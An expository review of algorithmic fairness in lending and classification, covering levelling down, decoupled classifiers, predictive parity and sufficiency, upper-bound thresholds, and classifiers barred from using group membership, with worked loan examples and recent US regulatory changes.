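Philosophers use the term *levelling down* for achieving equality by making the better-off worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, looked for it in two widely used fairness toolkits, using the toolkits' own examples. With Fairlearn, they trained decision trees on the Adult dataset and enforced statistical parity, equal true-positive rates (equal opportunity) and equal true-negative rates in turn. Each time, the equalised rate rose for the disadvantaged group and fell for the advantaged one. With IBM's AI Fairness 360 and a German credit dataset, they likewise achieved parity by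 both improving women's results and worsening men's.

They explain that reversing a classifier's least confident decisions loses the least accuracy. Closing a gap with as little loss as possible therefore usually means reversing some of these decisions in both groups. Closing it only by improving the worse-off group's results would mean reversing decisions about which the classifier is more confident. They add that fairness reports often give only the gap between groups, so readers can't tell whether either group's results have become worse.

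Their experiments do not show that the toolkits replaced repayers with defaulters at a fixed profile. Leveling down under statistical parity changes the profile, which a monotonic loss permits. In the ten-applicant example, the ordinary lender has a monotonic loss and still turns away the group A applicant with p = 0.60 to reach parity.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*, which set a floor for every group instead of requiring equal rates. With a 60% floor on approval rates, the lender in the example would keep its four loans in group A and make three in group B. Its expected gain would be 3.5, compared with 3.3 under parity and 3.7 with no rule. The floor prevents the rejection in group A but still requires the loan to the applicant in group B with p = 0.40, so it does not prevent the harm from that likely default.

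A penalty can also leave one group worse off than necessary without helping another. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) defines a model as *Pareto efficient* if no other model improves one group's loss without worsening another's. The researchers trained logistic regressions on three samples of American employment data, with men and women as the groups. As they varied the strength of a fairness penalty, the models moved clearly away from the efficient ones, so a different model could have served one group better without serving the other worse. Their penalty measured fairness between individuals rather than parity, so the result shows how a penalty can cause inefficiency but not how much a parity penalty would cause.

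To fix this, they take the fairness measure out of the loss that trains the model. An inner step minimises a weighted sum of the group losses, which is monotonic because no weight is negative. An outer step then chooses the weights that give the best value of the fairness measure. This follows the distinction Dwork and colleagues draw, since the measure is used to select among good models and never rewards a mistake directly.

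Tanji and colleagues also state that minimising the worst group's loss always gives an efficient model if the group losses are convex, but this is too strong when each group has its own classifier. If group B's error rate can't go below 40%, the worst group's loss is 40% whether the lender makes no mistakes in group A or gets 40% of its decisions wrong. This is the case w = 1/2 in Observation 1, where mistakes in the better-served group don't raise the joint loss until that group becomes the worse-served one.

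### Decoupled classifiers

Monotonicity also makes it easier to find the best classifier. A *decoupled* classifier is a set of separate classifiers, one for each group. Dwork and colleagues show how to build one with any ordinary learning method.

1. Divide the data by group.
2. For each group, and for each possible number of approvals, find the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes.
3. Calculate the joint loss of every combination of one classifier per group, and keep the combination with the lowest.

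If the joint loss is monotonic and the learning method finds the most accurate classifier for each number of approvals, no other decoupled classifier of the same type has a lower joint loss on the training data. For each group's classifier in the combination with the lowest joint loss, the second step has found one that approves the same number of people with no more mistakes. Substituting these classifiers leaves the profile unchanged and can't raise a monotonic loss.

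If the lender uses expected mistakes instead of recorded ones for the ten applicants, the second step produces six candidates per group: approve nobody, approve the applicant most likely to repay, approve the two most likely, and so on. The lender then checks 36 combinations instead of 1,024, and only six of them satisfy parity. Two groups of 10,000 people give about 100 million combinations, but each needs only a little arithmetic. If a rule fixes the profile in advance, the lender needs only one classifier per group.

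The guarantee fails for a loss that isn't monotonic. The lender with reversed payoffs in group B would not find its preferred choice this way, because approving the worst three applicants is not one of the candidate choices. Under parity it would approve all ten, which is worth 2.3 to it, compared with 3.7 for its preferred choice. Here the procedure protects group B's best applicants from a bad loss, but only because the second step counts mistakes and ignores the lender's payoffs.

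#### Why one classifier may not be enough

Even a classifier that knows each applicant's group may serve one group badly. Suppose that in group A, applicants with some feature repay and those without it default, while the reverse holds in group B. The four combinations of group and feature are equally common. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and approves everyone above a cutoff. It has a single weight for the feature, so it can't raise scores for having the feature in one group and lower them in the other. At best it classifies three of the four combinations correctly, so it gets half of one group wrong. Using a separate linear classifier for each group gets everyone right.

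Dwork and colleagues call the largest possible loss from sharing a classifier the *cost of coupling*. They prove that it is at least 1/4 for linear classifiers, linear regression and decision trees of limited size. In the 2017 version, they imagine members of the badly served group asking why the decision maker does not use a more accurate classifier for them that approves just as many of them. Under a monotonic loss, the decision maker could make this switch without raising its loss.

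Dwork and colleagues also give a small example with photographs. A linear classifier shared by men and women learned to recognise suits from 506 pictures of people wearing them, only 44 of whom were women. It was as accurate as separate classifiers for men and women (94.5%), but its list of the ten women most likely to be wearing suits was slightly different. The two pictures that were only in the shared classifier's top ten showed a tuxedo and a blazer, styles more typical of the men in the data. They present this as an anecdote, and two pictures can't establish more than that, but it shows how a classifier might rank members of a minority by their resemblance to the majority without losing overall accuracy.

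#### The test on 47 datasets

A small group may not have enough data to train its own classifier. Dwork and colleagues therefore add *transfer learning*, in which each group's classifier also learns from the other groups' data, weighted from 0 (ignored) to 1 (counted the same as the group's own). In theory, the best weight is 0 once a group has enough members. How many it needs depends on how differently the classifiers perform across groups.

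They tested the method on 47 public datasets (45 according to their description of the selection). They had no data on sensitive attributes, so they split each dataset into two groups using the first yes-or-no feature that put at least 100 people or items in each group. In one dataset, this feature was the row of the white king on a chessboard. They compared three versions of linear regression: one that could not use the group feature, one that could, and the decoupled version with transfer learning.

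The decoupled version had a lower loss than the alternatives on many datasets and a higher loss on far fewer. Without transfer learning, however, the single regression that used the group feature did significantly better than the decoupled version on several datasets.

The joint loss in this test was the average of the two groups' squared errors. It had no parity penalty, and the regressions predicted numbers without approving or rejecting anyone. The experiment therefore supports separate models with shared data, but it doesn't test what happens to within-group order when a fairness rule binds.

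Later work also suggests caution about small groups. Wang, Hsu and Diaz (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, derive conditions under which a classifier that ignores group membership always does worse than separate ones, but find that splitting need not help when data are limited. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, studied clinical prediction and found that models using group attributes often fail to improve predictions for every group, and can make them worse for some. Their check for this requires training only one more model. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) builds a similar safeguard into its method, under which each group's classifier should be at least as accurate for that group as a shared classifier or any other group's.

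These results are consistent with the guarantee, which concerns the training data and assumes a learning method that finds the most accurate classifier. With little data, the classifier that is most accurate on past applicants may do poorly on new ones. Dwork and colleagues also warn that decoupling with a bad joint loss could itself be used to discriminate, and that using separate classifiers is illegal for some purposes in some places.

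### Ties, approval numbers and labels

The condition requires only that the loss never fall when mistakes increase, so a loss that stays the same also satisfies it. Suppose a lender's loss counts mistakes in group A, ignores those in group B, and adds a penalty for violating parity. This loss is monotonic, but if the lender makes three loans to the five applicants in group B, all ten ways of choosing the three give the same loss, including choosing the worst three.

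To rule this out, the loss must strictly increase whenever mistakes increase within a group at a fixed profile. Dwork and colleagues do not discuss this strict condition, but it is the multi-group version of the one that Natarajan and colleagues use for a single group. By the exchange argument above, a lender that minimises such a loss always approves applicants in each group who are more likely to repay before those who are less likely to.

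| | Strictly monotonic | Monotonic, but with ties | Not monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs in a group | α > β | α = β | α < β |
| Weight w on the gap between group losses | Below 1/2 | Exactly 1/2 | Above 1/2 |

The middle column includes the lender whose losses in group B a public fund repays in full, and any lender that minimises only the worst group's error rate. A score can also have ties throughout, like one Natarajan and colleagues discuss that measures the squared difference between the number of people approved and the number who would repay. They say that it satisfies the ranking principle, but their proof shows only that approving people in order of p is as good as any other choice. A lender could get a perfect result on this score by approving the right number of people, even if they were the wrong people.

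The decoupling procedure breaks such ties sensibly because its second step keeps only the most accurate classifier for each number of approvals. Another method of minimising the same loss might choose a less accurate one.

Even strict monotonicity does not limit how many people the lender approves. Natarajan and colleagues give the example of a score that awards two points for each correct approval and one for each wrong approval. This score, with α = 2 and β = 1, satisfies strict monotonicity, but approving everyone maximises it, just as when β = 0. They compare strict monotonicity with a stronger condition, which requires a score to rise when the lender approves a larger share of repayers and also rejects a larger share of defaulters. The example score fails this condition. The condition rules out rewards for approving defaulters but still allows a penalty that is too small, such as the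 β = −0.25 that led the lender to approve nine of the ten applicants.

Finally, monotonicity is defined by the recorded labels, which may be wrong. Suppose the group B applicant with p = 0.90 repays the loan, but the records show a default because of a new collection account for another debt. Moving this person's loan to someone with no recorded default then counts as correcting a mistake. If such errors are more common in group B, the classifier that best matches the records may reject many of group B's best applicants, and a monotonic loss will favour it.

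Labels are also missing for rejected applicants, as Valdrighi and colleagues note, so the lender can't count its wrong rejections. At a fixed profile, counting the wrong approvals is enough, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections rise and fall together. But a new classifier may approve people whom the old one rejected, and then the lender can't count the wrong approvals either.

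## Requiring equal repayment rates among approved borrowers

Predictive parity requires approved borrowers to repay at the same rate in each group. Under this criterion, even a lender with ordinary payoffs and accurate probabilities can have a reason to approve the applicants in a group who are least likely to repay. Its prominent defenders include the company that developed COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Baumann and colleagues recount that the company answered accusations of racial bias by arguing that equal predictive values were the right test.

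Requiring predictive parity often lowers the decision-maker's expected gain only slightly. Among the ten applicants, the repayment rates of those the unconstrained lender approves differ between groups by only about 1 percentage point. The lender can close this gap by giving the applicant in group A with p = 0.30 a 10% chance of a loan, which brings both rates to 80% and lowers its expected gain from 3.7 to 3.66. In simulations of online advertising, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* likewise found that statistical parity cost platforms much more than predictive parity.

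The difficulty arises when the lender has to lower a group's repayment rate much further. Rejecting the riskiest applicants lowers the approval rate but raises the repayment rate among those approved. To lower the repayment rate, the lender has to approve riskier applicants. Once it has approved the whole group, it can lower the rate further only by rejecting applicants who are likely to repay.

### Why the largest selection can start from the bottom

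Baumann and colleagues first suppose that the repayment rate in both groups must equal some target r. If the lender makes n loans, its total expected gain is

n(αr + β(1 − r)).

Only n depends on who the borrowers are. As long as the expression in brackets is positive, the lender wants to make as many loans as possible, so in each group it looks for the largest set of applicants whose average p is r.

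The second step is to find that set. If r is above the group's average p, the lender approves people in descending order of p. The average p among its borrowers starts at the group's highest p and falls as the lender approves more people, and the lender stops when the average reaches r. It can't make more loans than this, because the top n people have the highest average of any n people, so every larger set has an average below r.

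If r is below the group's average, a lender that approves from the top down never reaches r, even after approving everybody. The lender instead approves from the bottom up to an upper-bound threshold, again stopping when the average among its borrowers reaches r. Every larger set has an average above r, because the bottom n people have the lowest average of any n people.

The lender then compares the possible values of r and picks the most profitable one. The proof assumes large groups with repayment probabilities spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. In small groups, the lender must use lotteries or accept approximate equality.

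If a lender starts by approving a whole group and then has to lower the average repayment probability among approved borrowers, it gives up the fewest loans by rejecting the applicants most likely to repay. Rejecting someone with p = 0.95 lowers the average more than rejecting someone with p = 0.80.

The best target is never below the average of the less creditworthy group, because raising a lower target to that average would allow more loans in both groups, each worth more to the lender. With two groups, an upper-bound threshold can therefore apply only to the group with the higher average.

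The ten applicants' probabilities can produce this result with different payoffs and group sizes. Suppose a repaid loan earns 7 and a default costs 3, so the ordinary cutoff is 0.3. Group A still has five applicants, but group B now has 100, twenty at each of its five probabilities. The lender breaks even on applicants with p = 0.30, and in the table it rejects them unless approving them helps it reach parity.

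| Rule | Loans in A | Loans in B | Repayment rate | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | All but p = 0.30 | p = 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40 | 81% in A, 67% in B | 240.5 |
| Best rule that keeps within-group order | Everyone | p = 0.90 and 0.70, and 58% of those with p = 0.40 | 71% | 232.1 |
| Best rule of any kind | All but p = 0.95, who has a 24% chance | p = 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40 | 67% | 235.5 |

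The lender loses about 5.0 by usually rejecting the best applicant in group A, but this lets it keep lending to everyone in group B with p = 0.40, which is worth 8.4. If group B were less than about twelve times as large as group A, the lender would do better to approve the best applicants first.

### The effect of group size

Baumann and colleagues found the same pattern in a synthetic experiment with these payoffs. They drew each group's repayment probabilities from a smooth distribution. In their populations 2 and 3, the average probability is 0.60 in the better-qualified group (called A here) and 0.39 in the other (B). These populations differ only in group size, with equally large groups in population 2 and a group A one-tenth the size of group B in population 3.

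| | Who gets loans in A | Who gets loans in B | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | p above 0.30 | p above 0.30 | 0.63 in A, 0.51 in B |
| Predictive parity, population 2 | p of at least 0.08 | p of at least 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Predictive parity, population 3 | p of at most 0.84 | p of at least 0.37 | 0.56 |

In population 2, predictive parity leads the lender to approve nearly everyone in group A and raise the cutoff for group B, the disadvantaged group. Statistical parity would instead lower group B's cutoff. The researchers expect predictive parity to commonly raise the disadvantaged group's cutoff in practice, because with a single cutoff that group's approved borrowers tend to repay at a lower rate.

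In population 3, group B is so much larger that raising its cutoff to 0.44 would be expensive. The lender instead accepts a lower repayment rate in both groups. That rate is below group A's average, so the lender has to reject group A's best applicants to match it. The distributions imply that it rejects about 12% of group A, applicants whose average chance of repaying is about 90%, and approves the people in that group who are almost certain to default.

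If the lender switches from the cutoffs for population 2 to this rule, it loses about 0.74 per member of group A and gains about 0.13 per member of group B. The switch therefore benefits the lender only if group B is at least about six times as large as group A.

Unlike in the self-fulfilling prophecy, the people passed over belong to the advantaged group, which the regulator was probably not trying to help. But a minority can be better qualified than the majority and still need protection from discrimination, and its members would then be at risk of being passed over.

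The same researchers also used the COMPAS data, where label 1 means a defendant reoffends and decision 1 means detention. They estimated each defendant's risk and tried three sets of payoffs, none of which produced an upper-bound threshold. They came closest when releasing someone who reoffends was ten times as bad as detaining someone who would not. Without a constraint, the best rule detained everyone with a risk above 0.15. Under predictive parity, the cutoff was 0.27 for Caucasian defendants and 0.05 for all others, so a court would detain almost everyone in the second group.

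The share of detainees who would reoffend was then 49%, about the same as the average for all non-Caucasian defendants. Any lower rate would have required an upper-bound threshold. The researchers note that a much smaller non-Caucasian group would have led to such a threshold, and the court would then have released that group's highest-risk defendants.

### Penalties on the gap in repayment rates

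A builder might penalise unequal repayment rates instead of forbidding them. Dwork and colleagues list equal positive predictive values among the aims a joint loss can serve, but such a penalty can make a joint loss non-monotonic.

With the earlier formula for wrong approvals, a group's repayment rate is

1 − FP/a = 1 − (ℓ + a − π)/(2a).

At a fixed profile, the approval rate a and the share of repayers π can't change, so the repayment rate among approved borrowers falls whenever the group loss ℓ rises. If group A has the higher repayment rate, more mistakes in group A narrow the gap between the groups.

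Suppose the joint loss is λ times the share of all decisions that are wrong, plus 1 − λ times the gap in repayment rates. There are N applicants in total, and group A gets m loans. Moving one of these loans from a repayer to a defaulter adds two mistakes, which costs 2λ/N. It also lowers group A's repayment rate by 1/m. As long as that rate stays at or above group B's, the move lowers the joint loss if

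(1 − λ)/m > 2λ/N, or λ < 1/(1 + 2m/N).

If approved borrowers from group A make up 5% of all applicants, accuracy must have at least 91% of the weight to prevent this. The required weight is higher when group A is smaller, because each bad loan changes the group's repayment rate more.

A penalty on gaps in false-negative rates has the same flaw, except that the lender can also close that gap by lending less to group A. Rejecting group A's riskiest borrowers only widens the gap in repayment rates.

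### When a cutoff for each group is still best

Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, give a condition that rules out upper-bound thresholds. The condition holds if, in every group, the repayment rate among people above the lender's ordinary cutoff is at least as high as the highest average p of any whole group. Every optimal rule under predictive parity then approves people above a cutoff in each group, possibly with a lottery for those exactly at the cutoff.

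The condition makes sense because it lets the lender equalise repayment rates without pushing the rate among any group's approved borrowers below that group's overall average. It always holds when no group's average repayment rate is above the lender's cutoff, since borrowers above the cutoff repay at least at that rate.

With their original payoffs, the ten applicants satisfy the condition because the lower repayment rate above the cutoff (80%, in group B) exceeds the higher group average (71%, in group A). Populations 2 and 3 violate it because the corresponding figures are 51% and 60%. But the best rule for population 2 still uses ordinary cutoffs, so violating the condition isn't enough to make an upper-bound threshold optimal. Whether one is optimal also depends on group size.

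A second theorem covers this case. Suppose there are two groups, and the majority's repayment rate above the ordinary cutoff is lower than the minority's overall average. If the minority is small enough, no optimal rule consists of an ordinary cutoff for each group. Zeng and colleagues prove this when the majority's share of the population is above

2/(2 + δ₁δ₂).

Here δ₂ is the share of the majority whose p lies between δ₁ above the ordinary cutoff and the cutoff that would raise the majority's repayment rate to the minority's average. These are people the lender would like to approve but would have to reject if it used ordinary cutoffs under predictive parity.

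This bound is very conservative. With the distributions in population 3, the best choice of δ₁ is about 0.07, which makes δ₂ about 0.12. The theorem then applies only if the minority is less than about 0.4% of the population, but in the synthetic experiment a minority of 9% was small enough.

The same paper presents an algorithm, FairBayes-DPP, that estimates the probabilities and then checks the condition. If the condition fails, the algorithm recommends a different fairness measure. Otherwise, it searches for the most accurate cutoffs that equalize repayment rates. In a simulation where the condition held, the fair classifier was at most 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the unconstrained one.

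The researchers also tested 27 attributes of faces in photographs, such as whether a person had bangs, with men and women as the groups. Only "young" violated the condition. This suggests that violations need not be common, but these face attributes are a poor guide to how often violations occur in lending.

They expect the condition to suit lending, where defaults are costly and cutoffs are therefore high, but repayment rates can be high too. In the credit data that Dudík and colleagues used, 92% of applicants repaid, which is above the 80% cutoff for a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. The condition fails if, for example, 95% of everyone in group A would repay but only 93% of the people above the cutoff in group B would.

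### Equal prospects among rejected applicants

Predictive parity compares only the people who got loans. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) reports that, under this and other parity criteria, rejected women still had to make more effort than rejected men to overturn the decision, although the two groups had similar default rates and credit scores.

A stronger criterion called *sufficiency* requires both predictive parity and equal false omission rates across groups. The false omission rate is the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid.

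This leaves the lender less freedom. Let r be the repayment rate among approved applicants and q the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid. If the lender approves a share a of a group whose average is π, then

π = ar + (1 − a)q, so a = (π − q)/(r − q).

Once r and q are fixed, so is the number of loans in each group.

For the same ten applicants, with the original payoffs and an 80% repayment rate, the average p among rejected applicants under predictive parity is 0.30 in group A and 0.27 in group B. Group A's figure can't go lower, because nobody in that group has a p below 0.30, so the lender has to raise group B's figure to 0.30. That means approving (0.48 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30) = 36% of group B, or 1.8 people instead of 2. The lender can do this by giving each of the two best applicants in group B a 90% chance of a loan. Sometimes it will then reject the applicant with p =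 0.90 and approve the one with p = 0.70.

Its expected gain is 3.54. A slightly higher repayment rate, about 81%, would raise the gain to 3.60 and reduce the departure from the order, but not eliminate it.

Baumann and colleagues prove that in all but one group, the best rules under sufficiency reject some people who are more creditworthy than others they approve from the same group. When the common repayment rate is above every group's average, an ordinary cutoff approves as many people as possible in each group and so leaves the smallest share of repayers among those rejected. This share generally differs between groups, but sufficiency requires it to be equal. The group with the highest share can keep its cutoff. In every other group, the lender has to raise the share by rejecting additional people who are as creditworthy, on average, as those it approves, unless the group's share happens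 to equal the highest already.

#### Scores with a limited number of values

The proof assumes that probabilities vary smoothly, but many real scores take only a few values, such as COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* finds the best rule under sufficiency for such scores, as long as they are calibrated within each group.

For each group, the method maps every pair of r and q that some rule could achieve. A rule satisfies sufficiency if its pair lies on every group's map, and the best such pair is always on the edge of the area the maps share. The algorithm follows this edge piece by piece and finds the lowest loss on each piece by solving a quadratic equation. To reach a pair inside a group's own map, the lender applies a cutoff to some applicants and approves the rest at random at the same overall rate.

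The researchers applied the method to credit scores for white and Black Americans.

| | Repayment rate, approved: white, Black | Would have repaid, rejected: white, Black | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.91, 0.79 | 0.20, 0.13 | 88.2% |
| Sufficiency | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.23, 0.23 | 86.8% |

The white group's new rule can't be a cutoff alone, so the lender no longer approves white applicants strictly in rank order. But Black applicants probably lose more. Both of their figures rise, which means the lender has become stricter with them and now turns away more people who would have repaid.

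In a test on predicting income in California, the researchers had to estimate the calibrated scores from data. The remaining gaps between men and women averaged less than half a percentage point, and accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 81.7%. With more groups, the maps may share no area, and the lender could then achieve only approximate equality.

The method assumes that r is at least as large as q, so that approved applicants are better risks than rejected ones. r must therefore be above every group's average, which rules out upper-bound thresholds. The paper presents this assumption as made without loss of generality, because one can swap the labels on the two decisions. But swapping approvals and rejections changes a lender's profit. When the cutoff is low and the better-qualified group is small, a rule that rejects the better risks can be more profitable than any rule the method considers.

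### Whether a lender would use such a rule

A bank is unlikely to disclose that it uses an upper-bound threshold, which rejects the applicants most likely to repay, but anyone who could compare the scores of approved and rejected applicants would easily spot it. Such a threshold also requires an unusual combination of circumstances: the better-qualified group must be small, and the lender's cutoff must be low compared with that group's average. The lender must also know each applicant's group and be free to change its decision rule, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* warns that either condition may not hold.

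A lender is more likely to adopt something similar without noticing. Many training methods add a fairness penalty to the loss and choose the classifier with the lowest total. As the formula for repayment rates shows, that classifier may reject some of the best applicants in a small group, even if nobody specified an upper cutoff.

If a regulator banned only upper-bound thresholds, a lender could get around the ban by rejecting strong applicants more often than weak ones, without rejecting all the strong ones. Approving applicants at random doesn't bring a group's expected repayment rate below its average, so any rule that does must favour worse risks in some way. A better regulation would require that, within a group, an applicant's chance of approval never fall as p rises.

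If predictive parity still applied, such a ban would also disadvantage group B, because the common repayment rate could no longer be below group A's average and group B would have to match it. For population 3, the same distributions give the following results with 100 people in group A and 1,000 in group B.

| | Loans in A | Loans in B | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-bound threshold allowed | 88 | 528 | 1,576 |
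| Upper-bound threshold banned | 100 | 408 | 1,524 |

The ban reduces the lender's profit by about 3%. Group A gets 12 more loans, which go to people with an average 90% chance of repaying. Group B gets 120 fewer, and the people who lose them have an average chance of about 40%. If default does serious harm, as Liu and colleagues assume, most of those 120 people may be better off without the loan. If access to credit matters more, the ban helps a few people in the advantaged group and harms many in the disadvantaged one.

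Allowing a small difference between the groups' repayment rates would avoid much of this conflict. With a permitted gap of six percentage points, the lender in population 3 would do best to approve everyone in group A, where 60% repay, and to lend to group B at a repayment rate of 54%. It would have no reason to reject its best applicants, and group B would get more loans than under either version of strict parity.

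## Classifiers that may not use group membership

Almost all the lenders discussed so far knew which group each applicant belonged to. A lender that doesn't know, or may not use this information, has to treat any two applicants with the same features alike. It can still reach statistical parity, but only by favouring features that are more common in group B, whether or not they predict repayment. Members of group B who lack these features get no help, and may lose loans to less creditworthy members of their own group who have them.

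### Four applicants and a credit union

Suppose a lender has enough money for two loans and receives four applications. It earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 1 on a default. One applicant has an account at a credit union whose members mostly belong to group B. Having the account does not affect anyone's chance of repaying.

| Applicant | p | Credit union account | Score with a bonus of 0.25 for the account |
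|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | No | 0.90 |
| A2 | 0.80 | No | 0.80 |
| B1 | 0.70 | No | 0.70 |
| B2 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.85 |

With no constraint, the lender approves A1 and A2, for an expected gain of 1.4. Parity requires one loan in each group. A lender that could use group membership would approve A1 and B1, for an expected gain of 1.2.

This lender uses a scorecard, which can add points for the account but not for the group. With the bonus in the table, it approves A1 and B2 and expects to gain 1.0. This satisfies parity, but the lender passes over B1 for B2, who is in the same group and less likely to repay. No choice of bonus would help B1, because B1's application is like A2's but slightly weaker, so any points that raise B1's score also raise A2's.

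The loss is strictly monotonic, and moving the loan from B2 to B1 would lower its expected value, but this scorecard prevents the lender from making that exchange. The earlier argument that such a loss keeps within-group order assumed that the lender could make it.

A more complex rule could approve applicants with a p of 0.90 or 0.70 and reject those with 0.80. That works here only because each of the four applicants has different features, so the features reveal each applicant's group. Among thousands of applicants, people with p = 0.70 and no account would come from both groups.

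### Why American lenders may have to ignore the group

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives American lenders a strong reason to use blind classifiers. Under the regulation, a creditor "shall not consider race, color, religion, national origin, or sex" in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless the law permits or requires it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). A lender that set a different cutoff for each race would be considering race. The regulation also limits when a lender may ask about these characteristics, with exceptions for purposes such as monitoring, according to the FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. A lender may therefore lack the data even to check for parity.

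Lenders used to be able to get around the ban with special purpose credit programs, which they could aim at a disadvantaged group. In April 2026 the CFPB finalised changes to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the changes, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that they practically end such programs at for-profit lenders. None of the three major changes it lists removes the ban on considering race or sex.

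The changes also weaken the legal pressure to reduce gaps in approval rates. The CFPB's amended *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* states that the Act does not provide for an "effects test", which would treat a neutral practice as discriminatory because of its results. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this is the second such lawsuit.

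### What blindness costs

Some training methods use group membership to learn a classifier that then makes decisions without it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML’s impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods *disparate learning processes*. They prove that such a classifier is never more accurate than separate cutoffs that approve the same share of each group, and is equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions.

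The proof compares the people on whom the two rules disagree. Both rules approve equally many people in each group, so for every person whom only the separate cutoffs approve, there is someone in the same group whom only the blind rule approves. With k such pairs, the lender's expected loss from blindness is

(α − β) × k × (the difference in average p between the two sets of people).

The separate cutoffs approve the people in each group who are most likely to repay, so the difference can't be negative. The four-person example has one pair, B1 and B2, and the loss is 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2.

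If the other features reveal the group completely, this loss disappears, because a flexible enough classifier can infer each applicant's group and apply separate cutoffs without taking the group as an input. Lipton and colleagues think this should be at least as legally suspect as using the group openly. They add that blind methods give the builder an incentive to collect features, such as the credit union account, that predict the group but not the outcome.

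#### Hair length and hiring

The main illustration uses 2,000 simulated job applicants, half of them women. The women average 5 years of work experience and the men average 11. The women also have longer hair. Past employers hired on work experience alone.

A classifier with no fairness constraint was 96% accurate at reproducing the old decisions, and hired women at 26% of the rate for men. Lipton and colleagues then applied a well-known blind method, which made the two rates nearly equal by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old process would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom the old process would have rejected.

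Accuracy fell to 74%. Separate cutoffs for men and women would have been about 80% accurate in the same simulated population, so most of the loss comes from requiring parity, and the rest from barring the classifier from using group membership.

#### Graduate admissions

Employers would not knowingly use hair length in a hiring model, so Lipton and colleagues also used real data from about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. Faculty had admitted men and women at almost the same rate. To simulate prejudice, the researchers changed a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. They then trained classifiers on half of the altered records and tested them on the other half.

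The remaining features predicted gender poorly. A model predicting gender from them would rank a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The blind method still used this weak information. It withdrew admission from 43 students in the test half, including five women whose other features were more typical of men. Many of the students it newly admitted were men with features more typical of women. Although five is a small number, the method was meant to help women, and these five would have done better without it.

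| Classifier | Women's admission rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 71.4% |
| Blind method, at its strongest | 77.6% |
| Separate cutoffs, same accuracy as the blind method | 78.3% |
| Separate cutoffs, less than 1% lower accuracy | About 100% |

The blind method did worse still at predicting default in records of 30,000 credit card customers. It reduced accuracy from 82% to 74% and lowered the ratio of women's to men's predicted default rates from 88% to 85%, slightly further from parity. Separate cutoffs for women and men could have made the two rates equal at the same 74% accuracy. Lipton and colleagues attribute the failure to the method's approximations, so it's weak evidence against blind methods in general.

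### The best possible blind rule

To separate the two problems, one has to know what a blind classifier could do at its best. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, work this out for two groups, assuming that probabilities vary smoothly. Let q be the chance, given an applicant's features, that the applicant belongs to group A. As before, t is the lender's ordinary cutoff and g is each group's share of the population. The best blind rule under parity approves an applicant if

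p ≥ t + κ(q/g_A − (1 − q)/g_B),

where the lender sets the number κ so that the approval rates match. The right-hand side is the same as

q(t + κ/g_A) + (1 − q)(t − κ/g_B).

When κ is positive, the first bracket is a strict cutoff for group A and the second is a lenient one for group B. Each applicant's cutoff is a mixture of the two, weighted by the applicant's probability of belonging to each group. If the features determine every applicant's group, q is always 0 or 1 and the rule becomes two cutoffs, one for each group, whose weighted average is t, as in the condition Liu and colleagues derived.

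Suppose the groups are the same size, t is 0.5 and κ is 0.05. The strict cutoff is then 0.60 and the lenient one is 0.40. Two members of group B apply.

| p | Chance of being in B, given features | Cutoff | Without parity | With parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 30% | 0.54 | Approved | Rejected |
| 0.43 | 90% | 0.42 | Rejected | Approved |

Because of the parity constraint, the applicant with p = 0.52 loses a loan while a riskier applicant in the same group gains one. Divol and Gaucher call a classifier *envy-free within group* if the fairness rule never causes one member of a group to lose an approval while another member of the same group gains one.

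They prove that when the features never reveal anyone's group with certainty, the best blind rule can be envy-free only if parity either only adds approvals to those the unconstrained lender would make or only removes some. If it does both, some people in each group will have reason for envy.

Being envy-free is a weaker property than keeping within-group order. In the credit union example, B2 gets a loan ahead of B1, which breaks the order. But the unconstrained lender would have rejected them both, so B1 has lost nothing and the decisions count as envy-free.

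Divol and Gaucher prove a stronger result for scores, such as credit ratings. If the ordinary score is distributed differently in the two groups, and every combination of features occurs in both, then no blind score can have the same distribution in both groups and keep the ordinary score's order within each. If one did, each blind score would correspond to a single ordinary score within a group. Since people with identical features appear in both groups, this correspondence would be the same in both, so the ordinary scores would also have the same distribution, which contradicts the assumption. Xu and Strohmer's rank-based adjustment avoids this problem only because it uses group membership.

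Under the best blind rule, a lender that raises its ordinary cutoff t approves fewer people overall but may start approving someone it used to reject, because κ also changes. Divol and Gaucher show how to construct such cases.

### Substitutes for the parity constraint

Many builders train a classifier by adjusting its scores a little at a time and watching the loss. Parity is hard to train for this way because it depends on how many scores are above the cutoff. A small adjustment usually leaves that number unchanged but sometimes makes it jump, so builders often replace the count with a function that changes gradually.

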